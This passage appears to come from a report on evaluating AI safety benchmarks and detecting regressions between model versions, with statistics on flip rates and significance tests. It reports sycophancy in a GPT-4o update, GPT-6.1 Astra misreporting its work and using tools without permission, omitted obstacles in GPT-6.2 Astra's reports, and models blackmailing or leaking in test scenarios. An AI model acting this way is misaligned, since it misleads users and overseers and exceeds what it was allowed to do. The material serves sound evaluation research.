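| R-Judge | Read records of agents at work and label each one unsafe or benign | 21 |
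| InjecAgent | Ignore instructions that an attacker has planted in a tool's output | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Decline harmful tasks that take several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Resist planted instructions while completing ordinary work | 5 |

R-Judge's headline metric is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

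F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Of the 571 records, 301 (52.7 per cent) are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish unsafe records from benign ones to some degree.

F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a benign record. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97 per cent of them and Llama-3.1-8B only 4 per cent, yet o3-mini had an F1 of 0.702 and Llama's published results imply about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on unsafe and benign records, separates the models clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.5.

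Eighteen models had usable results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Five of them show how differently the benchmarks rank the same models. The R-Judge column gives the share of benign records recognised, and higher is safer throughout:

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 (15th) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.81 (2nd) |
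| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint 17th) |

The choice of test items is unlikely to explain why the benchmarks disagree, because different halves of each benchmark's items ranked the models very similarly. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so they can all be valid despite disagreeing, but a developer cannot substitute one for another.

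AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so Llama-3.1-8B may rank first partly because it failed at harmful tasks it attempted. On InjecAgent, only 116 of the model's 300 responses were valid. Its score of 0.32 would be 0.74 if all the invalid responses counted as safe, and 0.12 if they all counted as successful attacks.

### A trade-off that disappeared

Early in the study, when Wang and colleagues had results for seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm was −0.64, which suggested that models good at recognising benign records were worse at declining harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Unrelated rankings of seven models would produce correlations that strong about as often.

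The figure for 18 models is not very stable either. It ranged from −0.22 to +0.39 when each developer's models were left out in turn. These results don't support a trade-off, but they don't show that the two abilities are unrelated.

### What remains after allowing for capability

How strongly R-Judge correlates with capability depends on the metric. Its correlation with MMLU was +0.76 for F1 and +0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 for the share of benign records recognised. The same benchmark could therefore pass or fail Ren and colleagues' check.

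Wang and colleagues also compared the safety scores with outside tests. They combined MMLU and GPQA into a knowledge score, removed the part of each ranking that this score predicted, and correlated what was left.

- Ordinary task success: knowledge had a correlation of +0.60 with success on τ²-bench, a customer-service test. None of the safety scores added anything detectable.
- Blackmail and leaks: in fictional scenarios, Mistral Large blackmailed someone or leaked information in 85 per cent of its decisions and o3-mini in 1 per cent. No safety score had a significant correlation with avoiding this behaviour.
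- Jailbreaks: AgentHarm had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreaks, with a 95 per cent interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so this shows that they agree about that behaviour. It is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

The two null results are weak. With 18 models, the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value was at least about 0.62. Each model ran each benchmark once, and the researchers planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so they call the whole analysis exploratory. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, not skill with tools. The models on the four benchmarks date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

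Wang and colleagues added newer models to the blackmail and jailbreak tests. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaks went from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40, though the data are compatible with no change. Knowledge does not determine how a model behaves in these scenarios, since models with similar knowledge scores got very different results. o3-mini scored 0.99 for avoiding blackmail and leaks, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19.

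### Averaging safety scores

A single ability score makes some sense for capability benchmarks because their rankings largely agree. The agent-safety benchmarks agree much less, with correlations of +0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A mean of the three therefore does not estimate a shared safety trait, and whoever calculates it is deciding how much each behaviour matters.

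Even the metric within one benchmark can change the result. These are simple means of Wang and colleagues' published scores on the three benchmarks:

| Model | Mean using R-Judge's benign records recognised | Mean using R-Judge's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.66 | 0.70 |

GPT-4.1-nano's score for completing harmful tasks was three times as high as Claude 3 Haiku's (0.58 against 0.19), but neither mean shows this. A developer worried about misuse would need these scores more than either average.

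Differences in capability can distort a safety average. If the suite consists of tests like TruthfulQA and ETHICS, a more capable model will probably score higher without any safety work. If the suite combines TruthfulQA with WMDP, a more capable model will probably do better on TruthfulQA and worse on WMDP. Its average could then stay the same even though it can answer more questions about biological weapons. Comparing models of similar capability would help with the first problem, but readers would need the separate scores to see the second.

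Another useful comparison is the score a model would get by always giving the same response. In the running example, a model that refused everything would get 100 for jailbreak resistance and 0 for answering harmless requests. Its mean on the two would be 50, compared with 80 for the untuned model and 76 for the fine-tuned one.

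## Where regressions hide

Publishing the separate scores behind an average shows which benchmarks went down, but the benchmark scores are themselves averages over items, and a suite covers only part of what a model does. A regression can therefore go unnoticed in four places:

| Where the model got worse | What a reader may see | What would reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|
| One benchmark in a suite | A higher average or more wins than losses | The difference on each benchmark |
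| One category of items, or one group of users, within a benchmark | A higher benchmark score | A separate score for each category or group |
| Single items | A level or higher score, even within each category | A comparison of old and new answers, item by item |
| A behaviour that no benchmark in the suite measures | Good results throughout | New tests, expert testers or complaints from users |

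### Benchmarks and categories

The easiest regression to find is a loss on one benchmark, because the scores are usually available. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied updates to several families of language models, including Microsoft's Phi. When Phi 2 replaced Phi 1.5, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on HellaSwag, 4.1 on PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and 18.2 on GSM8K (grade-school maths). On SAMSum, which tests summaries of chat conversations, the score for overlap with a reference summary fell from 37.5 to 36.2. The mean of the four scores rose by 7.3 points, so someone who needed summaries would miss the drop if they looked only at the mean.

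The same thing can happen within a benchmark. If a category makes up a share w of the items, then

change in score = w × (change in the category) + (1 − w) × (change in the rest).

The score on a category with 5 per cent of a benchmark's items can fall by 19 points without moving the overall score, if the score on the rest rises by one point. In the running example, general knowledge rose from 80 to 81. If 100 of its 1,000 questions were about medicine, the score on those could have dropped from 80 to 65 while the score on the other 900 rose to 82.8.

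To find regressions that affect particular groups of users, an evaluator needs items that represent each group and labels that identify those items. Liang and colleagues could compare dialects of English only because the tweets they used had such labels. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) used the CheckList method to sort test sentences by the linguistic skill they require, and found that regressions after an update were more common for some skills than for others.

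Smaller categories have noisier scores, so in a benchmark with dozens of them, a few scores will usually fall by chance. A fall in one category therefore needs a significance test before anyone acts on it.

### Flips on single items

Two versions of a model can have the same score and get different items right. A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. Suppose both versions answer 1,000 items:

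| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 780 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 34 | 166 |

The old model got 800 items right and the new one got 814. The update fixed 34 wrong answers but introduced 20 new ones, for a net gain of 14.

Let n be the number of items, B the number both versions get right, P the positive flips and N the negative flips. The positive flip rate is P/n and the negative flip rate is N/n. The old accuracy is (B + N)/n and the new accuracy is (B + P)/n. Subtracting one from the other removes B:

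change in accuracy = (P − N)/n = positive flip rate − negative flip rate.

Accuracy here rose by 3.4 − 2.0 = 1.4 percentage points. An update that repaired 14 items and broke none would produce the same two accuracies, as would one that repaired 200 and broke 186. An evaluator who kept only the scores cannot tell these cases apart, so finding flips requires storing the result for every item.

Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, point out that the negative flip rate can never exceed the new model's error rate, which makes it hard to compare updates with very different error rates. They propose the negative flip impact:

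negative flip impact = negative flip rate/new error rate.

It is the share of the new model's errors that the old model did not make, here 20/186, or 10.8 per cent. Sheng and Lu use a third measure, dividing the negative flips by the number of items the old model got right, which gives 20/800, or 2.5 per cent. They also call this the negative flip rate, so a reader has to check the denominator before comparing figures from different papers. Below, "negative flip rate" always means negative flips as a share of all items, and "share of right answers lost" means Sheng and Lu's measure.

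Fixing 34 items while breaking 20 is worthwhile if the items are interchangeable exam questions, but less so for people who have learned which requests work. Cai and colleagues imagine a virtual assistant that improves overall but stops understanding a user's favourite way of asking about traffic.

Flips also matter for security. In the running example, the new model blocked 72 per cent of 400 jailbreak attacks, up from 70 per cent for the old model, a net gain of eight. That could mean 48 newly blocked attacks and 40 newly successful ones. A company that had built filters against the 120 attacks that worked on the old model would then face 40 it had not prepared for.

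### What studies of updates have found

Xie and colleagues applied the negative flip rate, which came from image-recognition research, to language. They trained BERT, an early language model, on tasks from GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. Then they replaced it with a larger BERT, one of three related models, or the same BERT trained from a different random seed, the number that fixes the random choices during training.

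They report a negative flip rate of at least 1.98 per cent across these updates, against an average accuracy gain of 1.4 per cent. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the larger BERT gained 0.35 points in accuracy but had a negative flip rate of 2.82 per cent, eight times the gain. By the identity above, it must also have corrected about 3.17 per cent of the items.

Changing only the random seed produced negative flip rates (the share of items that go from right to wrong) of up to 3.56 per cent, according to the paper's text. Its results include a higher figure, 4.17 per cent on MRPC, a paraphrase test with about 400 items. Average accuracy on MRPC was 86.03 per cent both before and after the change, so about 17 items became wrong and another 17 became right.

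BERT is a small model by today's standards, and in each of these tasks it only chooses a label. Echterhoff and colleagues extended the work to larger models that also write text. In their experiments, a developer adapts a base model to a task by training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and has to train a new one when the base model changes. The table below shows some of their results, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

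| Update | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Negative flip rate | Positive flip rate | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag | 72.74 | 72.91 | 10.27% | 10.44% | 14% |
| Vicuna 1.3 to 1.5 | HellaSwag | 72.19 | 71.54 | 10.48% | 9.83% | 15% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 69.76 | 78.02 | 3.09% | 11.35% | 4% |
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | GSM8K | 24.45 | 33.09 | 8.49% | 17.13% | 35% |
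| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 3.41 | 30.02 | 2.01% | 28.62% | 59% |

In the first row, the score moved by less than a fifth of a point, while more than a fifth of the answers changed between right and wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues found that negative flips were generally most common when the two versions had similar accuracy. The last row has the lowest negative flip rate in the table, but only because Phi 1 had so few right answers to lose. Phi 1.5 lost most of them, so the rate would be high if it were calculated as a share of Phi 1's right answers.

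For summaries, which have no right or wrong answer, Echterhoff and colleagues counted any drop in the overlap score as a negative flip. By that definition, Llama 2 did worse than Llama 1 on 49 per cent of the conversations. But two equally good versions that wrote slightly different summaries would each score lower about half the time, so the researchers also measured the average size of the drops. They also argue for counting changes from one wrong answer to another, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake.

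Their remedy, the MUSCLE method, trains the new adapter further on the same task. Where the adapter predicts the wrong next token, the training pulls it towards the old model's prediction, and elsewhere towards the new model's. For Llama on HellaSwag, this cut the negative flip rate from 10.27 to 6.10 per cent, a reduction of about 40 per cent. But accuracy also rose to 79.53 per cent, which left fewer errors overall. The negative flip impact fell only about a fifth, from 38 to 30 per cent, so a large part of the improvement came from a better model rather than closer agreement with the old one. The method made little difference when the old model was much weaker than the new one.

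In August 2026, Sheng and Lu published a study of updates that developers had actually released. It covers five updates within a model family, each between models with seven to nine billion parameters, and one larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3 that they treat separately. The table gives the share of the old model's right answers that the new model lost, with the change in accuracy in points in brackets:

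| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Qwen2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
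| MATH (competition maths) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, yet on every benchmark, every update got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. Some of the largest regression percentages are less serious than they look. On MATH, Mistral's update failed 248 of the 449 problems the old version had solved, which is 55.2 per cent of those problems but only about 5 per cent of the full test of 5,000. The HumanEval percentages are based on 10 to 17 flips each. On GPQA, accuracy was close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, and a model that guesses again will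 on average lose three quarters of the answers it had guessed correctly.

Sheng and Lu mainly wanted to know whether a developer could predict which answers an update would break. On multiple-choice questions and simple maths, the best warning sign was low confidence in the new model's answer. On harder maths and code, measuring how differently the two versions rated the same text often helped, but no signal worked best everywhere.

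They then simulated sending the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. For the Qwen2 update on GSM8K, using the new model's confidence to pick those requests caught 40 per cent of the negative flips, while picking at random would catch 10 per cent. The old model also gets some requests wrong that the new one would have got right, so catching flips does not guarantee a better score. Of the three cases they present in detail, only Gemma on HumanEval had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. In that case the method caught five of 17 flips, and they chose the signals after seeing the results.

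### How many flips are noise?

A model's answers can vary from run to run, so some of the flips after an update could be sampling noise. If a model's chance of getting an item right is p, the chance that it gets the item right on the first run and wrong on the second is p(1 − p), which is 25 per cent when p is one half.

To check, an evaluator can run the old model twice and count the flips between the two runs. Suppose that in the example with 1,000 items, the old model has an even chance on 80 of them and always gives the same result on the rest. A second run would produce, on average, 20 negative and 20 positive flips. The 20 negative flips seen after the update would then be no evidence of harm, and the 34 positive flips would be expected if the update had repaired 14 items and changed nothing else. If the second run produced only five flips in each direction, noise would be a poor explanation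 for the 20 negative flips.

Running each version several times also shows which items have regressed. An item that goes from ten right answers in ten runs to none has regressed, whereas one that stays at about five in ten has not. Sheng and Lu cite Jon-Paul Cacioli (2026), who uses repeated runs in this way and argues that doing so is more reliable than counting flips from one run of each version.

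Sampling noise does not explain Sheng and Lu's own results, because they used greedy decoding, which should give the same answers each time the same model is run. But a tiny change to a model can still change an answer that was nearly tied with another. When a random broken answer on MMLU-Pro was paired with a random surviving one, the old model's confidence was lower for the broken answer in 74 to 84 per cent of pairs, so many of the broken answers were probably near-ties. On HumanEval, the figure was 44 to 64 per cent, about what chance would give, so the old model's confidence explains little about which answers broke there.

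Training adds another kind of randomness, and for this the control is to retrain the same model with a new seed. Cai and colleagues did so with two programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences:

| Change | Sentences newly wrong | Words newly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First program retrained with a new seed | 3.67% | 1.55% |
| Second program retrained with a new seed | 3.44% | 1.64% |
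| First program replaced by the second | 3.84% | 2.14% |

The replacement raised whole-sentence accuracy by 1.95 points. It broke barely more sentences than retraining did, but noticeably more words. Without the first two rows, a reader might have blamed the new design for nearly all of the regressions. Echterhoff and colleagues' main results compare only different base models, so some of their flips may come from retraining the adapter rather than from the new base model.

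Flips from a new seed still affect users, because a request that the retrained model now reliably gets wrong will keep failing after release. The seed control helps to identify the cause of the flips, and the repeated run shows whether they are real changes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Comparing answers item by item cannot reveal a change in behaviour that no item tests. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

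A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
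| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Sycophancy evaluation | | None in the release process |

OpenAI had not explicitly asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more worried about tone and style. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not part of its release checks. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users.

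OpenAI chose good measurements over a few testers' impressions and released the update because the trial users liked it. It completed the rollout on 25 April. By 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day, it began a full rollback to the previous version.

The user trial was particularly unlikely to catch the problem. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks can favour agreeable answers. The trial then judged the result with the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please users would probably do well. OpenAI also believes the problem may have come from a combination of changes that each looked beneficial when tested alone.

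This is OpenAI's own account, and it gives no scores, so outsiders cannot judge how good the evaluations looked or how strongly the testers objected. OpenAI does admit to an error of judgement as well as a missing test. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations and to let behavioural problems block a release even when other measurements look good.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, stopped the release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October, and it was expected to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release the model.

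Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

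The gains and losses may be connected. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Jain, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task meets resistance. A benchmark that rewards only finished tasks would count extra persistence as a gain, even if the model had exceeded its permissions to finish them.

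One of the two regressions closely resembles the twelve-point loss in honest reporting in the running example. A suite of coding, writing and office tasks could have shown GPT-6.1 Astra as a clear improvement. None of these news reports gives the size of either regression, so we cannot say how large a loss OpenAI was unwilling to accept.

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), but it did not remove the problem entirely. According to OpenAI's safety document for the release, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. OpenAI had also seen jailbreak resistance fall, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests the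 model refuses.

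## Testing whether a loss is real, and whether it is tolerable

A fall in a benchmark score may be due to chance, and a real fall may be too small to matter. Evaluators need a different statistical test for each possibility. A result that passes one test can easily fail the other.

### An error bar for one difference

The difference between two scores has a standard error, just as each score does. If the two versions of a model had answered separate samples of items, it would be

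SE of the difference = √(SE before² + SE after²).

For honest reporting in the running example, the two scores have standard errors of 3.24 and 3.49 points, which combine to 4.76. The 12-point loss is therefore about 2.5 standard errors. The same calculation for all twelve benchmarks gives:

| Benchmark | Difference | Standard error | Difference in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
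| Jailbreak resistance | +2 | 3.2 | +0.6 | −4.3 to +8.3 |
| Prompt-injection resistance | +2 | 3.4 | +0.6 | −4.8 to +8.8 |
| Truthfulness | +2 | 2.5 | +0.8 | −2.8 to +6.8 |
| Bias | +1 | 1.7 | +0.6 | −2.4 to +4.4 |
| Toxicity avoidance | +1 | 1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 to +3.0 |
| Privacy | +1 | 3.0 | +0.3 | −5.0 to +7.0 |
| Sycophancy resistance | +2 | 3.4 | +0.6 | −4.6 to +8.6 |
| General knowledge | +1 | 1.8 | +0.6 | −2.5 to +4.5 |
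| Mathematics | +1 | 2.9 | +0.3 | −4.7 to +6.7 |
| Instruction following | −1 | 2.3 | −0.4 | −5.6 to +3.6 |
| Answering harmless requests | −10 | 2.5 | −4.0 | −14.9 to −5.1 |
| Honest reporting of failures | −12 | 4.8 | −2.5 | −21.3 to −2.7 |

All nine gains lie within one standard error of zero, and only the two large losses have intervals that exclude zero.

As with a single score, the 95 per cent is not the chance that a particular interval contains the true change. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that calculating that chance requires also assuming how likely each size of change was beforehand.

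### Testing both versions on the same items

The formula above treats the two versions as if they had answered different questions. A developer normally gives both versions the same ones, and the item-by-item results then permit a tighter estimate. Only the flips contribute to the difference, a fact that Balachandran (2026) builds on in *Pay Only for Disagreement*. With P positive flips and N negative flips among n items,

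paired SE = √(((P + N)/n − ((P − N)/n)²)/n).

The update in the earlier example fixed 34 of 1,000 items and broke 20, raising accuracy by 1.4 points. The unpaired standard error is 1.76 points, so the gain looks like noise. The paired standard error is only 0.73 points, so the gain is 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance.

For right-or-wrong items, the unpaired formula treats the two versions' results on an item as unrelated. If they were unrelated on the honest-reporting benchmark, the two versions would get different results on about 94 of the 200 tasks. Two versions of one model probably agree much more often. For example, if the new version had failed 30 tasks that the old one passed, and passed six that the old one failed, the paired standard error would be 2.9 points and the loss would be 4.2 standard errors. The running example has no item-level results, so the calculations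 below use the unpaired standard errors, which are probably too large.

Miller calls the paired estimate a "free" reduction in variance, the square of the standard error, and recommends publishing it whenever two models are compared. In his worked example, the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, and he says that pairing cuts the variance by a third. His own formula gives a half. He then calculates that a benchmark needs about 969 questions to detect a three-point difference 80 per cent of the time, but the corrected figure is about 727. (The chance of detecting a difference of a given size is called the test's power.)

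Paired analysis also changes the comparison between Miller's two invented models, Dreadnought and Galleon. Dreadnought scored higher on two of the three benchmarks, but only Galleon's 2.5-point lead in competition mathematics is statistically significant.

### Related items, repeated answers and small benchmarks

Pairing does not account for related items, such as DROP questions that share a passage. For these, Miller gives a version of the paired formula that adds up the differences within each group before squaring the total.

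One of the two clear losses in the running example might not be clear if the test items are related. Suppose the 200 agent tasks were 40 scenarios with five variants each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.3. The tasks would then provide about as much information as 91 independent tasks. The standard error would rise from 4.8 to 7.1 points, and the 12-point loss would be 1.7 standard errors.

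An evaluator can reduce the noise from a model's randomness by running each item several times and averaging the results. Each item's average should be treated as one score, because counting every answer as a separate item would make the standard error far too small. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Two answers per item cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of items.

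Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. In his true-or-false example, the variance at a temperature of zero is as high as it would be with a single random answer, and repeating the question no longer reduces it. An unchanged model also does not always behave the same way. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware and the test environment among the sources of variation. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, found that changing only how requests were batched altered the substance of 11 to 21 per cent of a model's open-ended chat responses.

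These formulas also need a reasonably large benchmark. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual error bars work with thousands of items but are usually far too narrow with fewer than a few hundred. In the extreme case where a model answers all 30 questions on a competition-mathematics test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, though a model with a true success rate of 91 per cent would get a perfect score about one time in 17.

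### Twelve tests at once

When nothing has changed on a benchmark, a test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. With twelve such independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent. Benavoli and colleagues think researchers must control this rate whichever test they use to compare pairs of algorithms.

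The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/12, or 0.0042. The loss on harmless requests has a p-value of about 0.00006, well below that threshold. The loss in honest reporting is the largest in the table, but its p-value is 0.012, so a report that listed only the differences significant after correction would omit it.

Demšar recommends Holm's procedure as a more powerful alternative. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. The p-value for the honest-reporting loss would now have to be below 0.0045, which it is not, so the loss is still not statistically significant.

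Suppose the true loss in honest reporting is 12 points. A single test on 200 tasks would detect it 71 per cent of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for twelve benchmarks, the chance falls to 37 per cent, and for sixty benchmarks to about 21 per cent. Adding benchmarks therefore makes each regression harder to detect with a corrected test, as well as harder to see in an average.

A correction for multiple comparisons is appropriate if the developer wants to announce one of the nine gains as real, since with enough benchmarks at least one score will rise by chance. When the aim is to find harm, a false alarm usually leads to some extra testing, while a missed regression reaches users. An evaluator can therefore use the uncorrected threshold to choose which benchmarks to retest on fresh items. If nothing had changed, the chance that a particular benchmark would show a significant fall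 both times is about 0.025², or 0.06 per cent. The chance that at least one of twelve benchmarks would do so is still below 1 per cent.

### Why "no significant regression" is weak evidence

Developers often check for harm by looking for a statistically significant fall, and are reassured if they find none. But a test with too few tasks can miss a real fall, so a model is more likely to pass this check when its developer collects less evidence. If the developer in the running example had used 50 agent tasks instead of 200, the same drop from 70 to 58 per cent would have been 1.3 standard errors, and the developer could truthfully have reported no significant regression.

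An even weaker rule compares the confidence intervals of the two scores and fails the new model only if its interval lies entirely below the old one's. (Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use this rule for capability benchmarks in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.) For the intervals to separate, the drop must exceed

1.96 × (SE before + SE after),

whereas a test of the difference requires only 1.96 × √(SE before² + SE after²). When the two standard errors are equal, the overlap rule demands a drop 41 per cent larger.

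On a benchmark with 500 items, a score of 70 per cent has an interval from 66.0 to 74.0, and a score of 62 has an interval from 57.7 to 66.3. Because these intervals overlap, the rule would pass a new version that dropped from 70 to 62, although a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.007. The rule would also pass the model in the running example on honest reporting, where the intervals run from 63.6 to 76.4 before the safety training and from 51.2 to 64.8 after it.

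*A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists this reading of overlapping intervals as a false interpretation. In the simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, checking whether 84 per cent intervals overlap came closest to reproducing an ordinary test at 0.05. An evaluator with both scores does not need this workaround, because the interval for the difference is no harder to calculate.

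### Showing that a loss is small enough

Non-inferiority testing reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the new model is worse than the old one by at least a set margin. The evaluator chooses this margin in advance, as the largest loss they will accept as harmless. The model passes only if the data would be unlikely under that assumption. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends such a test when a new model has advantages that its score does not reflect, such as lower cost. A safety improvement could also be such an advantage.

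For a margin of M points, the model passes if

difference − 1.96 × SE > −M,

which means that the whole 95 per cent interval must lie above −M. (Some evaluators use 1.645 instead of 1.96, which allows wrong passes 5 per cent of the time instead of 2.5.)

With a margin of two points, instruction following does not pass, because its interval extends down to −5.6. The interval also extends up to +3.6, so the benchmark is too small to show whether the model lost more than two points. Of the twelve benchmarks, only toxicity avoidance passes. The two large losses demonstrably exceed the margin, and the other nine results, including eight of the nine gains, are inconclusive.

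Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) compare the two approaches in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In one example, a model's true loss is 20 points, the tolerance is 5 and the standard error is 10. A rule that releases the model unless the test detects harm releases it 56 per cent of the time, while a non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

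They also simulated evaluations divided into slices, such as languages or groups of customers, with 512 observations in each. One slice was slightly beyond its tolerance and the rest had improved. The table shows how often each rule released the model:

| Release the model if | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every observed loss is within the tolerance | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| No slice is significantly beyond the tolerance, after a Bonferroni correction | 93% | 99% | 99.7% |
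| The test shows every slice to be within the tolerance | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The 99.7 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks. The bad slice lost 2.2 points and the tolerance was 2, so releasing that model would do little more harm than the evaluator had agreed to accept. But the middle row shows that the Bonferroni correction makes a harm-detection rule more lenient as slices are added.

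### How many items a margin requires

A non-inferiority test can demand far more items than most benchmarks have. If the model has not changed and both versions are right on a share p of the items, the number of items needed per model for 80 per cent power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/M².

For instruction following, with p = 0.84 and a margin of 0.02, this comes to about 5,300 items. With the developer's 500 items, an unchanged model would pass the test only about 14 per cent of the time. If the true loss were one point, half the margin, the developer would need more than 21,000 items.

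Pairing reduces these numbers because it replaces 2p(1 − p) with the share of items that flip. If 9 per cent of items flipped, about 1,800 items would be enough for an unchanged average.

Balachandran goes further, noting that if two versions of a model give different answers on less than 2 per cent of inputs, accuracy cannot have fallen by two percentage points, whatever the right answers are. An evaluator can therefore sometimes approve an update without marking any answers. In Balachandran's experiments, 56 per cent of the audits of harmless updates needed no marked answers. When marking was necessary, the method needed a median of 327 marked answers, compared with 2,906 for a random sample.

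Most of those experiments did not involve language models, and the ones that did used models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The method requires that identical answers get identical scores, which excludes open-ended responses rated by a judge. It seems best suited to minor changes, such as compressing a model to run more cheaply. In Echterhoff and colleagues' study, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 changed more than a fifth of the answers on HellaSwag from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

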